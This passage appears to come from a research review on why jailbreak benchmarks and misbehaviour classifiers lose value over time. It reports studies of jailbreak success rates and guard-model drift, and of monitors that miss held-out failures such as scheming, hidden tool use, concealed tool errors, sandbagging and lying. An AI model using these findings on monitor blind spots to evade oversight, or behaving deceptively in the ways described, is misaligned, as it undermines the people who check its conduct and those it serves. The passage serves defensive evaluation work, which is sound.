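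*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) provides the best support for slow drift. In about a million conversations from an earlier WildChat release, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly the same over time. Creo and colleagues take this as evidence against an escalating arms race. But they didn't test a detector, and jailbreaks can change completely in wording and tactics without becoming more complex. They also counted any conversation with toxic messages from both sides as a successful jailbreak, even if the user hadn't tried to get around a safeguard.

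Some models have also become harder to jailbreak. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. If shared templates no longer work on these models, the attacks that still succeed will come from more persistent people and may have little in common with those on JailbreakChat.

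A commercial guard model provides more direct evidence against relying on slow drift. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the model that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. By June, the company had found 15 new types of threat that needed an update. The researchers tested the March version on six of them, using prompts from real traffic.

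| New threat | F1 score of the March version (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 |
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 |
| Misinformation about territorial claims | 21.6 |

The same version scored between 77 and 94 on six general test sets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a similar gap for another guard model, whose accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones.

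Ming and colleagues chose these threats because they were getting past the guard model, so the scores are a poor measure of how fast its average performance declined, but they do show that large gaps can appear within three months. Some of these gaps may reflect changes in the correct labels as well as drift in p(x), the distribution of prompts. For example, if a regulator or customer adds gambling to the list of forbidden topics, the correct label for an old prompt about gambling changes.

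The March version also made both kinds of error, flagging harmless prompts and missing harmful ones. On role play, it caught 97% of harmful prompts but flagged 67% of harmless ones. On gambling, it caught only 43% of harmful prompts, so retraining it on its own labels would have added more than half of the harmful gambling requests to the training data as harmless.

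## How red-team test sets go out of date

Attacks change over time, so a test set becomes less representative of current attacks, just as a detector's training data does. Developers can also read published test sets, so a model's score can improve while the model stays about as easy to attack as before.

A test set can lose its value in four ways. Developers may patch its exact prompts while close variants still work. The prompts may leak into training data, so that a model learns to refuse those prompts but not other requests for the same harm. Every model may pass (saturation), so the test can no longer distinguish good defences from better ones. Or attackers may switch methods, so that the test covers attacks few people still use.

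Test sets often go out of date in several ways at once. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a hypothetical 2024 test built on security flaws in open-source programs. By 2026, maintainers have fixed most of the flaws and people have written about them online, so a new AI agent scores higher partly because it has already seen the answers. The test also lacks the kinds of flaw that have become common since 2024.

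### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the models may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

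One reason for doubt is that about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard model that lets almost everything through would score much higher on the public set. The last two columns of the table correct for this with estimates calculated from Young's accuracy figures. The ranges cover every possible result on the 10 new harmless prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
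| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap nearly disappears, because the model was about equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's gap hardly changes, so the mixture doesn't explain it.

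Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, such as a script to hijack computers, while the new ones mostly use a professional pretext, such as a supposed vendor asking how to get into a company's database. Young designed the new prompts to be hard to detect, and some are hard to call harmful. One published example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which an office manager could reasonably want to know.

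The public prompts are a rough check on the leakage explanation, because if publication made prompts easy, all the public collections should have been easy. The ten models together misjudged between 9% and 28% of the prompts in JailbreakBench's categories, which are plain harmful requests, but 55% and 57% of those in two public collections of jailbreaks. The prompts that at least seven of the ten models misjudged included well-known role-play jailbreaks. Difficulty clearly matters a lot, and it could account for most of Qwen3Guard's gap. The gap would still be a serious weakness, since real attackers use pretexts too.

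A better test of leakage would use new prompts written the same way as the old ones. Models trained before the old set came out should do equally well on both sets. If later models did better only on the old set, leakage would be the likely reason.

Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between its scores on the two test sets, at 6.5 points, but it was wrong about half the time on both. In 11% of cases it wrote an ordinary chatbot answer instead of a safety label. A guard model that guessed at random would have no gap, so the gap is useful only alongside the score on new prompts.

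### Old disguises and new wording

Patching is easier to see in attacks on chatbots. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later version added Fable 5.1. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and an attack counted only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

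The static attacks disguised requests in six familiar ways, including encoding them, splitting them up and putting them in role-play templates. Franco tried all six on every request, for a total of nearly 47,000 attempts per model. Of these, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%).

TAP, the adaptive method that revises its prompts after reading the model's replies, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5. Comparing these rates with those of the static disguises slightly favors TAP, because a whole TAP search counts as one attempt while each disguise counts separately. But even if every static success had involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on at most 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5.

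PAP, the method based on persuasion strategies, reworded each request only once and got no feedback from the target, yet it succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 7.6% of those to Fable 5.1. So an attack apparently doesn't have to adapt to its target to succeed against a modern model, as long as its wording is new. A developer who tested only the old disguises would have missed almost all of these failures.

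Results for one version of a model are also weak evidence about the next. With TAP and PAP combined, the success rate fell from 5.8% for Opus 4.8 to 2.7% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% for Fable 5.1. The changes also differed by topic. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while PAP's success rate on requests about crime and fraud rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

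The size of the decline is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates on every topic, but its success rate on child safety fell. This is a fair point, though a new attacker might be better at some topics and worse at others. Some independent evidence also suggests a decline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

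### Refusing often and being robust

A model can score well on a test of harmful prompts because it handles them well or because it often returns nothing. Franco separates the two by counting blank replies:

attack success rate = share of prompts that get a reply × share of those replies that are harmful

The first column of figures for each attack below follows from the other two.

| Model | TAP: got a reply | TAP: harmful replies | TAP: success rate | PAP: got a reply | PAP: harmful replies | PAP: success rate |
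| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 84% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 98% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Fable 5 | 52% | 9.7% | 5.0% | 61% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 72% | 12.1% | 8.8% | 80% | 9.5% | 7.6% |

Under TAP, Fable 5 looks much safer than Opus 4.8, but nearly all of the difference comes from blank replies. When the two models did reply, their replies were harmful about equally often. Under PAP, the models still differ greatly when blank replies are excluded, so Franco concludes that they differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion.

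The corrected figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the models replied to different prompts. Blank replies also offer protection, since they give an attacker no help. They may come from the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs on the Fable models. Franco tested no harmless prompts, so the study can't show whether the blank replies went mainly to dangerous requests or to anything that looked odd.

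An old test set is especially bad for telling these apart, because a model may have learned what published jailbreaks look like. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports possible signs of this. The benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each model 264 plain harmful requests and then jailbreak versions of them. The resilience gap is the share of safe answers without an attack minus the share under attack.

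Across eight open models, unsafe answers rose by an average of 7.6 points, from 11.1% to 18.7%, when requests were rewritten as jailbreaks. But three of the larger models answered the jailbreaks more safely. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including errors by the automated judge, models failing to understand the rewritten request, and models refusing the jailbreak's form without recognising the harm in it. Harmless requests rewritten in the same way would help test the last explanation, because a model that reacts only to the form would refuse those too.

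### Rebuilding attacks from their mechanisms

If developers patch exact prompts, testers can keep the idea behind a prompt and discard the wording. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*, testing models from four companies on requests about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. They collected techniques from research papers, code repositories and online forums, then wrote a new, general version of most of them. The café owner's request, for example, would lose the actor and the reviews and become a fictional framing that could hold any request.

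The collection has 67 building blocks: 23 ways to present a harmful request, 21 additions such as an invented persona, 17 ways to transform the text, and 6 follow-up messages. They combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

To save money, they tested in three stages. They first tried each jailbreak on eight requests in each of five subject areas. If it worked on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones there. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 requests in that area, and counted it as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

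Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert's were universal in at least one area, compared with 18 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or against the slightly older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Rebuilt attacks can evidently expose serious weaknesses in current models. It is less certain that they work better than the published originals, because the report doesn't compare the two directly. Timm and colleagues only expect copied prompts to do worse. Franco's results for the old disguises fit that expectation, but the role-play jailbreaks that still beat Young's guard models show that patching is uneven.

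The leaderboard was also saturated at the top from its first edition. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 tie at zero, although Franco's adaptive and persuasive attacks got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 on 22% of requests about exploiting software flaws and from Fable 5 on none. The 75% threshold hides attacks that work only some of the time, and Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost. They present the test as a minimum standard, which is sensible because failing it is strong evidence of a weak defence, but passing it doesn't establish that a defence is strong.

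Saturation can affect tests of dangerous abilities too. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training could run influence campaigns, and its score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the campaigns' targets were simulated.

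### A published prompt that models fail

Leakage normally makes a model look safer than it is, but Aithos argues in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* that it can also teach a model to fail. The evidence comes from a scenario published in November 2023, in which an AI agent managing investments is under pressure to trade on inside information. Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length groups, and ran every prompt 100 times on each model.

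Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in about 85% of runs with the published prompt, but almost never with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, and almost never with much shorter or much longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Aithos suggests that Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had seen the scenario in training, and that this made them more likely to misbehave when tested on it.

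The pattern is weak evidence for that cause. Claude Haiku 3, whose training data should predate the scenario, also failed most often on the published prompt and variants of similar length. Aithos suggests that the prompt's length and structure happen to be good at triggering the behaviour in such older models. That is plausible, and it could also explain the newer models' results. Researchers publish a scenario because it produced striking failures, so rewritten versions will often cause fewer failures even if no model has seen the original.

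The details aren't clear evidence of memorised text either. Qwen 3 failed about as often on rewritten prompts of similar length as on the original, and Llama 3.3 also failed often on longer ones. Changing a prompt's length also changes other things, such as how much pressure the scenario describes. A convincing experiment would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data include the published scenario. Until someone does that, the safer conclusion is that a single published prompt is a poor measure of a model's general behaviour and could make it look better or worse than it is.

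### What each remedy costs

Testers can hide a test, mark it, give it an expiry date or replace it regularly. All four make a score more trustworthy in some way, but most make it harder to compare with other scores.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Cost in comparability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden test set | Prevents deliberate training on the prompts | Outsiders can't rerun the test or check its scores |
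| Marker string | Helps developers filter out accidental copies | None |
| Expiry date | Stops people from relying on old results | Ends a series of scores, perhaps too early |
| Regular replacement | Keeps up with patches and new threats | A score can change because the test did |

Keeping a test private protects best against leakage. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rated 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how well they guard against losing value over time. AILuminate, a safety test from MLCommons that keeps its official prompts private, scored 75. The private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52, while the public version scored 9. Anthropic's published red-teaming data scored 5, and 20 of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less.

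These scores are expert ratings of precautions, not measurements of how long the tests lasted, so secrecy raises the score by design. Some of the raters had worked on AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues compared the ratings with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks, but considered seven too few to draw conclusions. They also accept that open tests are often better for research, because other scientists can repeat the work and see which examples a model got wrong.

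MLCommons keeps the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark hidden, but tries to limit the drawbacks by publishing the scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates, and by letting authorised auditors inspect the attacks. Everyone else has to trust the results, which is harder when the judge's error rate is still above its target. The attacks also become less secret with use, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the prompts to the developer.

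A marker string is a unique run of characters that test makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. It takes little work to add, but it works only if developers look for it, and it is lost when someone quotes a prompt in an article without copying the marker. The insider-trading dataset carried a marker, but that didn't settle whether later models had seen the scenario.

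McGregor and colleagues define a reliable benchmark as one that supports decisions for a stated length of time, which implies an expiry date, but that date is hard to choose. Tactics collected for WildJailbreak by mid-2024 still exposed weak open models at the end of 2025, while Sangfor's guard model needed updates for 15 new threats within three months. A fixed date would probably be too early for the WildJailbreak tactics and too late for the threats Sangfor faced. Retiring a test once most models pass it would suit both cases better, though it wouldn't reveal whether the test had leaked into training data.

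Regular replacement is the only one of these remedies that deals with new threats. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* compares it to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Developers already do some of this. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new, harder tests of its safeguards.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, measured how much replacement disturbs a ranking. They used four published attack methods to rewrite 200 requests from HarmBench, then kept the 500 prompts that got past the most of four small open models. On ten other models, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench itself. The researchers then built a second set without any of the first set's prompts and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

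τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs of models that change order) / (all pairs)

The result was 0.82. Ten models make 45 pairs, so this means four of them changed order. That is a small change for a completely new set, but it describes only the rankings, not the scores. The two sets also came from the same requests and methods, so a set built around new threats would probably change the ranking more.

The test became harder but no better at distinguishing between models. With the 500 prompts, 71% of model pairs had clearly different scores, compared with 76% for HarmBench, because most prompts now worked on most models. Choosing the best prompts for each request in turn instead raised that share to 84% and lowered the average success rate to 73%. The method also relies on small models to choose the prompts, which worked for the models of early 2025 but may produce few useful prompts for models that resist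 every static attack on the leaderboard.

Testers can keep results partly comparable by running the old and new editions on the same models for a while. The resilience gap also helps, because it compares each edition's attacks with plain versions of the same requests. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has no such overlap between old and new tests. Running the newer attacking model against Fable 5 as well would have shown how much of the rise from 2.7% to 8.2% came from the change of attacker.

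## Misbehaviour classifiers and kinds of failure they were not trained on

Developers need a misbehaviour classifier most for kinds of misconduct that nobody has seen yet. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, and the company paused access to the model.

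It is hard to measure how well a classifier would catch failures like these. By the time researchers know a failure well enough to write test cases for it, developers have usually added examples of it to their training data, so a classifier may score well only because it was trained on that failure.

### Holding back known failures

Feng and colleagues got round this problem with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven known kinds of failure, then tested the models on those seven:

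- Jailbreaks, including requests in code.
- Hiding tool failures. In one example, a tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that it has created their playlist.
- Hidden tool use, such as emailing the user's data to someone while answering a maths question.
- Insecure code, written without warning the user.
- Scheming, where the assistant's private reasoning includes a plan to harm the user without getting caught.
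- Extreme sycophancy, or lavish flattery in place of an honest answer.
- Controlling advice, which subtly pushes the user into compromising behaviour.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to search the training conversations for each kind of failure they had held out. The model flagged less than 3% of the conversations for each of six kinds, and 7.8% for controlling advice. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

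The underlying models' pretraining text probably still described flattery and scheming. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn what counts as unsafe mostly from later training. But a truly new failure might be missing from the pretraining text too, so MOOD may be somewhat easier than detecting such failures in practice.

### Two measures of unfamiliarity

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a guard model works better alongside a detector of unfamiliar input. The detector scores how much a conversation differs from the safe ones in the training data. They mainly used two such scores.

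Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the safe conversations, then looked at the probability p it gave to each of the n tokens (words or parts of words) in a new conversation:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. Higher values mean a more surprising text.

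Mahalanobis distance uses the guard model's activations, the numbers that represent a conversation inside the network. The researchers calculated the average activations μ for safe conversations and their covariance Σ, which captures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For a new conversation with activations h:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

For a single number, this is its distance from the average in standard deviations. A difference of 5 is large if the number normally varies by about 1, and small if it varies by about 10.

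Feng and colleagues added a weighted unfamiliarity score to the guard model's own score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so they needed no examples of the held-out failures.

### What the combined detectors caught

The table shows recall, the share of bad conversations caught, for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Each threshold is set so that the guard model falsely flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

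| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
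| Hiding tool failures | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven held-out types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Average of all eight types | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The guard model caught 91% of familiar failures but on average only 31% of held-out ones, which rose to 39% when both detectors were added. The averages Feng and colleagues report are higher because they include the familiar type. Almost all of the improvement from adding the detectors was on failures in ordinary conversation. The three kinds that involve tools or code nearly always went undetected, which suggests that detectors trained on chat may be poor at monitoring agents.

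Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, which helps explain its failures. Flattery raises it by adding many surprising words, but a lie about a playlist can be a single ordinary sentence that barely changes it.

Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. A classifier learns only the features that separate its training categories, so a new kind of input can resemble the training data on those features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with image classifiers. For one trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, Mahalanobis distance barely distinguished dogs from the training images, with an AUROC of 0.54. The features that would reveal a new category also vary by category, so developers can't select them in advance.

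Feng and colleagues saw signs of the same thing in one guard model, whose activations for familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers fell along the same line, and Mahalanobis distance helped less with them. Even so, the guard model's activations worked better for this purpose than the original pretrained model's, so training a classifier does not simply erase the useful information.

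### Compared with a much larger model

Adding the two detectors to a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 raised its average recall across all eight types from 29.3% to 36.7%. A guard model about 20 times larger from the same family reached 36.0% without the detectors. Feng and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar input can help more than using a much larger guard model.

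The Gemma results are less encouraging. The smallest Gemma guard model reached 34.8% with both detectors, while the largest reached 40.4% without them. The detectors improved the largest model's score by only 0.4 points, though Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model.

The gain also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. When false alarms were limited to 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, adding Mahalanobis distance to the Gemma 9B guard model raised the same average only from 33.7% to 34.9%. With a 2% limit, the average rose from 44.1% to 56.3%. The method helped less at the stricter limit, and busy services are likely to need strict limits.

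### False alarms on harmless but unusual text

Those limits apply only to familiar conversations. To test harmless but unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance.

When the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used for Mahalanobis distance, the false positive rate fell to 7.6% and average recall across all eight types of failure stayed at 44.8%. So a developer can fix a known source of false alarms with only a few examples. But real users start many kinds of unfamiliar but harmless conversations, and someone has to notice each kind and confirm that it is harmless. Perplexity may be the better choice at first, since it gave about three-fifths of the combined gain with a ninth of the Swahili false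 alarms.

The combination with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili but only 2.7% of conversations in which the assistant hid a tool failure, a kind of dishonesty it was not trained on.

### Whether variety teaches misconduct in general

Feng and colleagues tested whether a guard model trained on enough different failures would learn to recognise misconduct in general. They moved some of the held-out failures into the training data. Training on hidden tool use raised recall on hidden tool failures from 0.6% to 28.4%, but that could just be because the two are similar.

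One experiment tested whether variety in the training failures helps, apart from their similarity to the failure being tested. For each kind of failure, it compared a single guard model trained on all six other kinds with a group of six guard models, each trained on one of those kinds. The group caught a conversation if any of its models flagged it. If variety itself helps, the single model should do better.

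With Gemma 2 9B, it did much better on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool use (41% against 24%), but about equally well or worse on the other five kinds. The advantage on scheming appeared with all six base models tested. The comparison may understate the value of variety, because six classifiers that can each flag 1% of harmless conversations can together flag up to 6%. Still, these results give no way to predict which new failure a more varied training set would help with.

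### Lie detectors that learned the setting

A larger study, which covered only lying, found even less benefit from variety. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings.

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so the researchers first asked each question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked it again in a situation that gave the model a reason to say something else. In one setting, the model was a spokesperson answering questions about a client's criminal conviction. In another, it was a chess program that would be deleted if it played too well. In a third, the researchers put a star next to a wrong answer, and some models chose that answer but gave a different reason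 for their choice.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the same model without training it. Neither longer training nor combining more types of lie closed the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

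Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. For example, training a detector on one case of a model denying an ability helped with the deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role play.

Larger models often did better with no training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about lies. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the prompt. Both did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves.

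Qwen's near-perfect score probably overstates its ability. In some settings, the transcript included an explicit instruction to lie, which makes the answer easy for any reader who can see it. The final labels also came from prompting GPT-5, so the score may partly reflect agreement between the two models about what counts as a lie.

### When the labels may be wrong

The first labels came from simple signals, such as a model changing its answer under pressure. About 25% of these labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a statement differently if it seems to be its own, 46% changed. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the type of lie, with at most ten examples per type.

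Random labelling errors can't easily explain the results, since the detectors learned the familiar types almost perfectly. Consistent errors could, because a detector can learn a judge's habits as easily as it learns signs of lying. Hopkins and colleagues offer three other explanations:

- The model may not know why it gave its answer. A model that followed the star may sincerely invent a reason afterwards, so it has no lie to report.
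- Some of the lies may be reflexes. An unsure model may agree with a user because of how the question was worded, with no plan to mislead anyone.
- The situation may change what the model believes. A model playing a spokesperson may hold different beliefs in that role, and the detector then learns to spot the change of role.

The first explanation matters mainly for models that report on themselves, and it fits the finding that models judged other AIs more accurately. If either of the others is right, the examples labelled as lies have less in common than the researchers assumed, and even an ideal lie detector would score badly on some of them. The study did not test the explanations against one another.

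### Lies with better evidence of belief

In *Did you lie?*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving tried to make the labels more reliable. They trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief, and kept only transcripts in which the model's written reasoning showed it held the belief. One model assumed the user was a woman and chose French word endings to match, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

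Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three trained detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to. The scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on lies that models had been trained to tell.

Two of these detectors were activation probes, which read a model's internal state. The third, from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), detects lies from a model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated follow-up questions. That paper reported that a detector trained in a single setting also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies told in sales conversations. In the new test, the detector's score fell from 0.85 to 0.50. It was also close to guessing when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, so an unfamiliar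 kind of lie was enough to make it fail, even when the model had no special training.

GPT-5.5 Pro, prompted to read the transcripts, including the reasoning, scored 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the selection method favoured it, because every lie in the test came with reasoning that revealed the hidden belief. They also warn that more capable models may get better at keeping such clues out of their reasoning.

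### Training for one category and testing on another

Fine-tuning can also make a detector miss more of a new kind of misconduct than it did before. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 3,010 test cases in three categories: safety violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias; and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored. Each case of misconduct has a harmless counterpart for the same task.

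The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on different subsets of a dataset of 153,581 examples. Training on insecure code cut the false negative rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, and the model wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless code. But the false negative rate for specification gaming in code, which the training data did not cover, rose from 49% to 86%. Training on the full dataset still left it at 70%. Training on sycophancy lowered the false negative rate almost everywhere, but only because the model flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless cases.

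The results for the larger Qwen3-8B help explain the increase in misses. Before training, it caught 57% of specification gaming in code but also flagged 47% of the harmless counterparts, only slightly better than guessing. After training on insecure code, it caught 10% of the specification gaming and flagged 1% of the harmless counterparts. The model had mostly become less likely to flag anything, though the flags it still raised were more reliable. Yang and colleagues collected yes-or-no verdicts, so they couldn't test how much of the lost detection a lower threshold would recover. A developer who tested only on insecure code would not have seen this drop.

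### The case for stronger general readers

These results suggest giving a capable general model a description of misconduct and having it read the transcripts, instead of training a classifier on old examples. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, using agents that secretly pursued a harmful goal, such as adding a back door to a company's systems. The transcripts included the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

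Storf and colleagues developed the readers on 2,000 transcripts that language models wrote from a general definition of scheming, with no real past failures. They used these transcripts to choose among 15 prompts and three frontier models. They then tested the chosen readers on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real computing environments, where automatic checks showed whether the harmful task had succeeded. The best readers scored about 0.86 on AUROC restricted to false positive rates below 20%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect reader scores 1.

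Further work on the prompts mostly didn't help, and some of it made the readers worse. With Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, choosing the best prompt added 0.19 to the score of an untuned baseline, and fine-tuning on the 2,000 transcripts gave no significant further gain. A reader developed on transcripts from the test environments themselves scored 0.81, so the artificial examples probably weren't what limited the others' scores. However, Storf and colleagues tried only one fine-tuning set-up, and their test excluded failed attempts and used only blatantly harmful goals.

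General-purpose models also have to be strong to catch these failures. Feng and colleagues prompted models they had trained to follow general instructions but not to classify safety. The one built on Gemma 2 9B caught an average of 13.6% of the held-out failures, less than half as many as the guard model. When asked to rate how well a conversation followed a set of principles, four of the other five caught none at the 1% threshold, and the fifth, Qwen2.5 32B, did no better.

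More capable monitoring models can also raise too many false alarms. In AutoMonitor-Bench, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 15% of misconduct and flagged 36% of harmless cases. When it had to quote evidence, it missed only 7% but flagged 58% of harmless cases. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt mainly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. GPT-4o mini's misses fell from 36% to 18%, while its false alarms rose from 32% to 48%. These are older models, and current ones may well do better.

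Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies content by reasoning from a written policy, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the reasoning approach for emerging harms, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where speed matters less. This advice concerns harmful content, but it seems sensible for misconduct by models too.

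The evidence supports using strong general-purpose models to detect unfamiliar misconduct, but it doesn't show how well they handle failures that are new to them. Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.5 Pro were probably trained on a great deal of text about sycophancy, deliberate underperformance and scheming. Feng and colleagues retrained their small guard models without such material, but nobody has done this with a frontier model. Old failures are still useful for choosing a detector's prompt and setting its threshold, even where training on them adds little.

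A reader also needs some description of what to look for. Starting from the effects of a failure can loosen that requirement. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, reports that reasoning models can find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. This should work best for failures that users notice. A user who believes a lie about a gym playlist might not complain until they next go to the gym.

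## Detectors carried over to another model's behaviour

A detector can fail even on a familiar kind of misconduct if a different model produces it. Developers keep replacing their models, so a detector built from an old model's failures eventually has to work on a new model's text, or on its internal state if the detector is an activation probe.

### How an activation probe works

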